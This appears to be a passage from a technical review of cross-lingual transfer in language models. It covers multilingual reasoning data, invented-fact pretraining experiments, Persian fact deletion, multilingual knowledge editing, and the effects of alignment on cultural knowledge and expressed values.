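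Ordinary instructions in many languages had a similarly large effect. When they made up 10% of the mixture, reasoning in the question's language rose from 46% to 89% for languages without reasoning traces, and accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. When they made up more than about 30%, the model began to skip reasoning.

English traces remained important for maths, where accuracy kept rising as Mofakhami and colleagues added more of them. For open-ended writing, a tenth of the English data worked as well as all of it. English may have been important for maths because there was more of it, with well over a million English traces and only a few thousand in most other languages. Dhaliwal and colleagues, who used the same amount of data for every language, found that six other languages could replace English even in maths.

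### Choosing which other-language data to add

*COMPASS* (Flynn, 2026) selects individual examples, whereas most of these experiments add whole languages. The method turns texts into vectors, groups them by meaning and looks for topics that are common in the expected use of a language but rare in its training data. It fills these gaps with examples from other languages, then trains a small set of added parameters for each target language while keeping the base model fixed. If Swahili users often ask about medicine and the Swahili data contain little of it, the method prioritizes medical examples in other languages over data from Swahili's closest relatives.

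Flynn reports better results than selection by linguistic similarity on three models with up to eight billion parameters. This agrees with the hate-speech and sentiment experiments, where a dataset's content often mattered more than its language. The method uses the questions in an evaluation set, without their answers, to estimate what users will ask, so a developer who must guess future questions may gain less.

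*CONGRAD* selects examples by how well their gradients agree across languages. This criterion is more directly tied to interference, but it requires computing a gradient for every candidate. In *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026) instead mix English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese sentences within one example. Every combination of two, three or four of these languages raised Gemma-2-2B's average score across all four. Mixing sentences might also encourage a model to switch languages in its own answers, which their reading-comprehension and multiple-choice tests would not reveal.

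## Transfer of facts and cultural knowledge

Training a model in one language usually improves skills such as solving puzzles in many other languages, but facts transfer much less reliably. Transferring cultural knowledge may itself be harmful. For example, a model might answer a question in Greek about the emergency number with "911", the US number, instead of the Greek one.

The main experiments on facts concern pretraining, or continued pretraining, in which an already trained model learns from a large amount of raw text in a new language. Other evidence comes from knowledge editing, which directly changes some of a model's parameters. Most of the evidence on culture comes from fine-tuning itself.

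Even skills transfer unevenly between languages. In *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), three small models played simple games against themselves, with each side reading the game in a different language, so that a difference in win rate would reflect a difference in skill between the languages. English was the strongest of eight languages on average, and Hebrew was among the weakest. When Gemma 4 read a game of tic-tac-toe in German but reasoned in English, it closed 89% of the gap between its German and English results, which suggests that much of the gap came from the reasoning and not from misreading the game.

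### Why invented facts make a cleaner test

If a model trained on English and Arabic correctly answers in Arabic where Albert Einstein died, it may have learned this from English text, learned it from Arabic text, or guessed a plausible city. Nobody can reliably count how often a real fact appears in billions of words of each language. With an invented fact, researchers control how often it appears in training and in which language, and a model that was never trained on it can only guess.

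Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They produced varied documents about each fact in two languages and mixed them into the pretraining text. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, giving 16 combinations of 128 facts each. After pretraining, they tested every fact in both languages with multiple-choice questions.

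They then fitted a straight line to the accuracy in language A:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

The transfer score from B to A is 100 × β_B / β_A. If 100 more Arabic documents about a fact raised Arabic accuracy by 20 points, and 100 more English documents raised it by 1 point, the score from English to Arabic would be 5%. The reported score averages the two directions. Larger models learn all facts better, and dividing by β_A helps keep this from being mistaken for better transfer. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, so the score is only a rough exchange rate between exposures in the two languages.

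### Almost no sharing in pretraining

| Pretraining languages | Parameters | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9 |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9 |
| Two copies of English with separate vocabularies | 360 million | −2.6 |
| Two copies of English with separate vocabularies | 7 billion | −1.5 |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English ones | 360 million | 12.6 |
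| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English ones | 7 billion | 12.5 |
| English and Russian, with Russian words mapped to English ones | 360 million | 23.3 |

In the smaller English–Arabic model, seeing a fact in the other language helped less than 1% as much as seeing it in the test language. Slightly negative scores are noise around zero. The model still predicted text slightly better than one trained only on one language's half of the data, so something other than facts transferred. Mixing the two languages within documents raised the score only to 2.2%, and rewarding the model for giving translations similar vectors raised it to 2.5%.

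Gaber and colleagues used two copies of English to look for the cause. They gave every word piece a second entry in the vocabulary, so the copies had identical grammar and spelling but no entries in common. The model still did not transfer facts between the copies, even when their text was identical except for the invented facts. The vectors for the two vocabularies had a similar overall structure, but the model had not matched each word piece with its counterpart.

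This seems to contradict K and colleagues' Fake-English experiment, in which an inference skill transferred almost as well without shared word pieces. The two results are compatible if the skill depends mainly on the general structure of sentences. To recall a fact, a model must connect particular names and words across languages, and similar structure does not provide those connections.

Gaber and colleagues next forced each pair of twins to share part of their vectors. Sharing 20% of each vector gave a score of 8.6%, and sharing half gave 82.7%. When twins started with identical vectors that could then diverge, the score was 78.6%.

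For real languages, replacing each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%. A shuffled dictionary, which shares word pieces but not their meanings, gave 3.0%, and writing the Arabic words in Latin letters gave −0.3%. The vocabulary entries therefore need to match in meaning.

Separate vocabularies are enough to keep facts from transferring, but they may not be the main remaining barrier between real languages, since mapping the words left the English–Arabic score at about an eighth of its maximum. Gaber and colleagues suggest that errors in the mapping and differences in grammar account for the remaining gap. Model size may also matter, since the ordinary English–Arabic score rose from 0.9% to 5.9% with a model about 20 times as large, and the strongest current models are probably much larger still.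 However, size made no real difference for the two copies of English.

Tests with invented facts may also overstate how hard it is to transfer facts about famous subjects. Einstein's name appears in many contexts that help a model connect its Arabic and English spellings, whereas Cultramive appears only in the inserted documents.

### Removing the subjects from Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied real facts by deleting them from the training text. They continued pretraining a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion word pieces of Persian, plus some English to limit forgetting. They tested 500 facts, each with one right answer and four similar wrong ones. For a person's place of birth, for example, the wrong answers were cities in the same region.

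Before training, they deleted either every Persian sentence that contained both the subject and the answer or every sentence that mentioned the subject at all. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text that mentioned neither.

| Model | Persian accuracy, all facts (%) | On facts it got right in English (%) | On facts it got wrong in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
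| All Persian text | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Sentences with subject and answer deleted | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| All sentences with the subject deleted | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Other sentences deleted | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

The middle column shows the transfer score. After Oji and colleagues deleted every mention of the subjects, the model gave the right Persian answer for 39.9% of the facts that it got right in English. The 26.0% floor is instead the English-only model's Persian accuracy on all 500 facts. It is above the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that even this model could use some cues. The fair comparisons are 39.9% with 27.5%, and 32.4% with 26.0%.

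The gap between 27.5% and 39.9% is evidence of some transfer. If the lower figure reflects guessing and cues, the model carried over about (39.9 − 27.5) / (100 − 27.5), or 17%, of the facts it got right in English. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the right English answers were lucky guesses, with no knowledge to transfer.

Transfer improved with the number of times a subject appeared in the English text. It was close to the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Oji and colleagues also report that facts about globally known subjects transferred better than facts about Persian ones, at 41.5% against 25.0%. The 25.0% figure is based on only about 24 facts, because the model had little English knowledge of Persian subjects to transfer. It got just 21% of the Persian-related facts right in English, about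 the rate of guessing.

Deleting every mention of a subject also deletes the text from which a model could learn that a Persian spelling refers to the same person as an English one, so the test may understate transfer in ordinary training. Deleting only sentences that contained both the subject and the answer gave a higher score, 48.9%, but left clues elsewhere in the documents. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral template sentences, Persian accuracy on all facts fell to 28.0%, perhaps because the model saw the same few sentences so often.

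Models sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored, so a wrong answer in one language does not prove that the model never stored the fact. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that searching through other languages at question time brought out facts that a model missed when asked in one language. This worked even for facts on Wikipedia in the language of the question.

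These experiments have not yet used deletion or invented facts to test ordinary fine-tuning. The most direct test would put Gaber and colleagues' facts into instruction-tuning data in one language. Attempts to remove facts after pretraining also suggest weak sharing across languages at that stage. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that unlearning in English typically has limited and inconsistent effects in other languages.

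### Editing facts in several languages

Knowledge editing updates individual facts in a model without retraining it. It treats part of a feed-forward layer as a memory, in which a matrix W maps a key vector k to a value vector v = Wk. The key represents a subject and a relation, such as the United States and its president, and the value makes the answer more likely. An edit changes W so that the key produces a new value. Because all languages use the same W, an edit in German can alter what an English key produces.

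Suppose that an earlier English edit used the key (1, 0), and a new German edit with the key (0.6, 0.8) must raise one output by 0.8. The smallest change that does this adds (0.48, 0.64) to the matching row of W, but it also raises the output for the English key by 0.48, which damages the earlier edit. Adding (0, 1) instead raises the German output by the same 0.8 and leaves the English output unchanged.

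The null space of the earlier keys is the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. A projection matrix P removes everything else from an update. If K holds the earlier keys, then PK = 0, so

(W + ΔW P) K = W K

and the earlier edits stay intact. In practice, the null space is approximate. It also shrinks as edits accumulate, so the protection may become costly. If the German key were also (1, 0), no protected update could change its output at all.

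Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025) introduced LangEdit in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*. LangEdit recomputes the projection matrix P after every batch of 100 edits, while an earlier method, AlphaEdit, computes it only once. The team made 2,400 edits, 400 in each of six languages, and tested the models on the new facts and on four multilingual tasks, including XNLI and PAWS-X.

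| Model | New facts, AlphaEdit / LangEdit (%) | Other tasks, before editing (F1) | Other tasks, AlphaEdit / LangEdit (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 / 82.5 | 69.3 | 60.6 / 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5 / 93.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 / 74.1 |

LangEdit recovered nearly two thirds of the loss that AlphaEdit caused in Llama's other abilities. AlphaEdit caused no such loss in Qwen, and LangEdit's gains there were small. MEMIT, an older method without the projection, damaged Llama so badly that it got only 1.5% of the new facts right.

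Sun and colleagues measured interference by comparing these models with ones edited in a single language. The multilingual Llama scored 3.2 to 15.2 points lower on the other tasks with AlphaEdit, depending on the language, and 0.2 to 9.3 points lower with LangEdit. However, the multilingual models also received six times as many edits. Making 2,400 edits in English alone would show how much of the damage comes from mixing languages.

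Editing facts in many languages at once was less accurate than editing one language at a time in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026). Lee, Shin and colleagues computed updates for 700 facts in each of 12 languages and merged them. With MEMIT on Llama 3.1, the best merged update reached an average accuracy of 59.6%, against 63.9% for editing one language at a time. Across their four combinations of model and method, the gap was four to ten points. Adding the 12 separately computed updates gave an accuracy of about zero, while averaging them gave 46% to 49%. A plausible reason is that translations have overlapping keys, so each update also partly edits the fact in the other languages and the sum overshoots.

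### When alignment lowers scores on cultural questions

For facts that are the same everywhere, more cross-lingual sharing is better. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested whether methods that increase sharing also erase culturally specific answers. They used Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They measured universal knowledge with Global MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, and cultural knowledge with BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries. They removed the country names from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

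Three of the methods were forms of fine-tuning. Instruction tuning on translated conversations raised universal knowledge by 0.9 points. Instruction tuning with an added reward for similar middle-layer vectors across translations raised it by 2.3 points. Preference tuning, which favoured answers in the question's language, raised it by 1.9 points. The fourth method did not change the parameters. It shifted the model's internal vectors towards English at inference, which added 0.3 points.

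All four methods lowered the cultural scores. Preference tuning lowered them the most, by 3.4 points, and plain instruction tuning the least. The fine-tuned models also chose answers associated with the United States or Britain more often when the question was in another language.

Some of the cultural knowledge remained. Han and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors for questions that named a country and its vectors for the same questions without the country. Adding this difference to the instruction-tuned model's vectors raised its cultural score from 46.9% to 48.1%. The correction worked best in layer 28 of 48, while shifting the vectors towards English helped universal knowledge most in layer 20. The correction helped less in the two models with the strongest alignment, and Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural knowledge is lost for good.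 That conclusion is too strong, because a better correction might still recover the knowledge.

Alignment may also be only part of the cause. All the conversations were translated from the same English dataset, so the fine-tuning could have taught the habits of English speakers directly. A control with the same number of conversations written by native speakers would separate the two effects. The test also uses language as a proxy for country. It accepts only Spain as the setting for Spanish, so it may count a good answer for a Mexican user as an error.

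Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, found much less harm. They fine-tuned three models to rank the possible answers to a question in the same order in every language, using questions whose answers do not depend on culture. Accuracy on 125 questions about geography and customs did not fall systematically. For Qwen2.5, the largest drop on questions whose right answer differs between English and Chinese or Persian was 1.5 points. When models wrote free answers to BLEnD questions, accuracy in languages other than English changed by less than a point for Qwen2.5 and Aya, but fell by up to 4.28 points for Gemma 3.

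The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The fine-tuning by Qi and colleagues had little effect on anything unlike its training data. For example, training on factual sentences hardly changed consistency on academic multiple-choice questions. Training with such narrow effects would be unlikely to damage cultural knowledge. Qi and colleagues also started with instruction-tuned models, which may already have lost some cultural knowledge, whereas Han and colleagues started with a pretrained one. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) argues that post-training in general compresses cultural signals, because post-training data focus on reasoning and alignment.

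Sharing can also make cultural knowledge available in other languages, which helps when someone asks in English about life in Indonesia. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) fine-tuned a model on cultural answers chosen for their agreement across languages. Scores on questions in English rose by 5% on average across 16 regions, but scores fell on questions in Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese, which each had less than 1% of the cultural data.

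### How fine-tuning shifts expressed values

Values are harder to score than facts because there is no right answer to compare with. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) took 237 questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries, and turned them into sentences with a gap, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work". They then compared the probabilities that mT5, a multilingual model from Google, gave to "important" and "unimportant". They did this in 13 languages, before and after fine-tuning.

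The fine-tuning data were 2,000 or 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran in Persian, Korean, Hindi or Russian, plus English news. The model learned only to fill gaps in the text, with no labels or instructions about values. After 2,000 sentences from the Bible or the Quran, its answers changed on 9% to 43% of the questions, depending on the test language and the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia or news, they changed on 7% to 35%.

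Fine-tuning in one language changed the values that the model expressed in others, but there is little evidence that it transferred the values in the text. Only 14% of the changes were unique to one fine-tuning language. Among the news sources, fine-tuning on the politically neutral Reuters tended to change the most answers. The test language mattered more than the fine-tuning language or the source, which suggests that some answers were close to a tie and that any training could easily change them. Even before fine-tuning, three sizes of mT5 agreed on only about 80% of the answers.

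Fine-tuning often moved the model's answers closer to those of real survey respondents, but the match remained poor. Joint fine-tuning on all four languages changed about 31% of answers on average, compared with 28% for fine-tuning on a single language, and better preserved the differences between countries. After fine-tuning on one language, the model expressed more similar values across the test languages.

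Choenni and colleagues then used TRAK, an attribution method, to trace the changes to training sentences. When fine-tuning in two languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. When fine-tuning was in Russian, up to 62% of the influential sentences were the same across test languages. They conclude that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause of the shifts. Repeating the fine-tuning with scrambled sentences would test this, because the shifts should largely remain if meaning is not the main cause.
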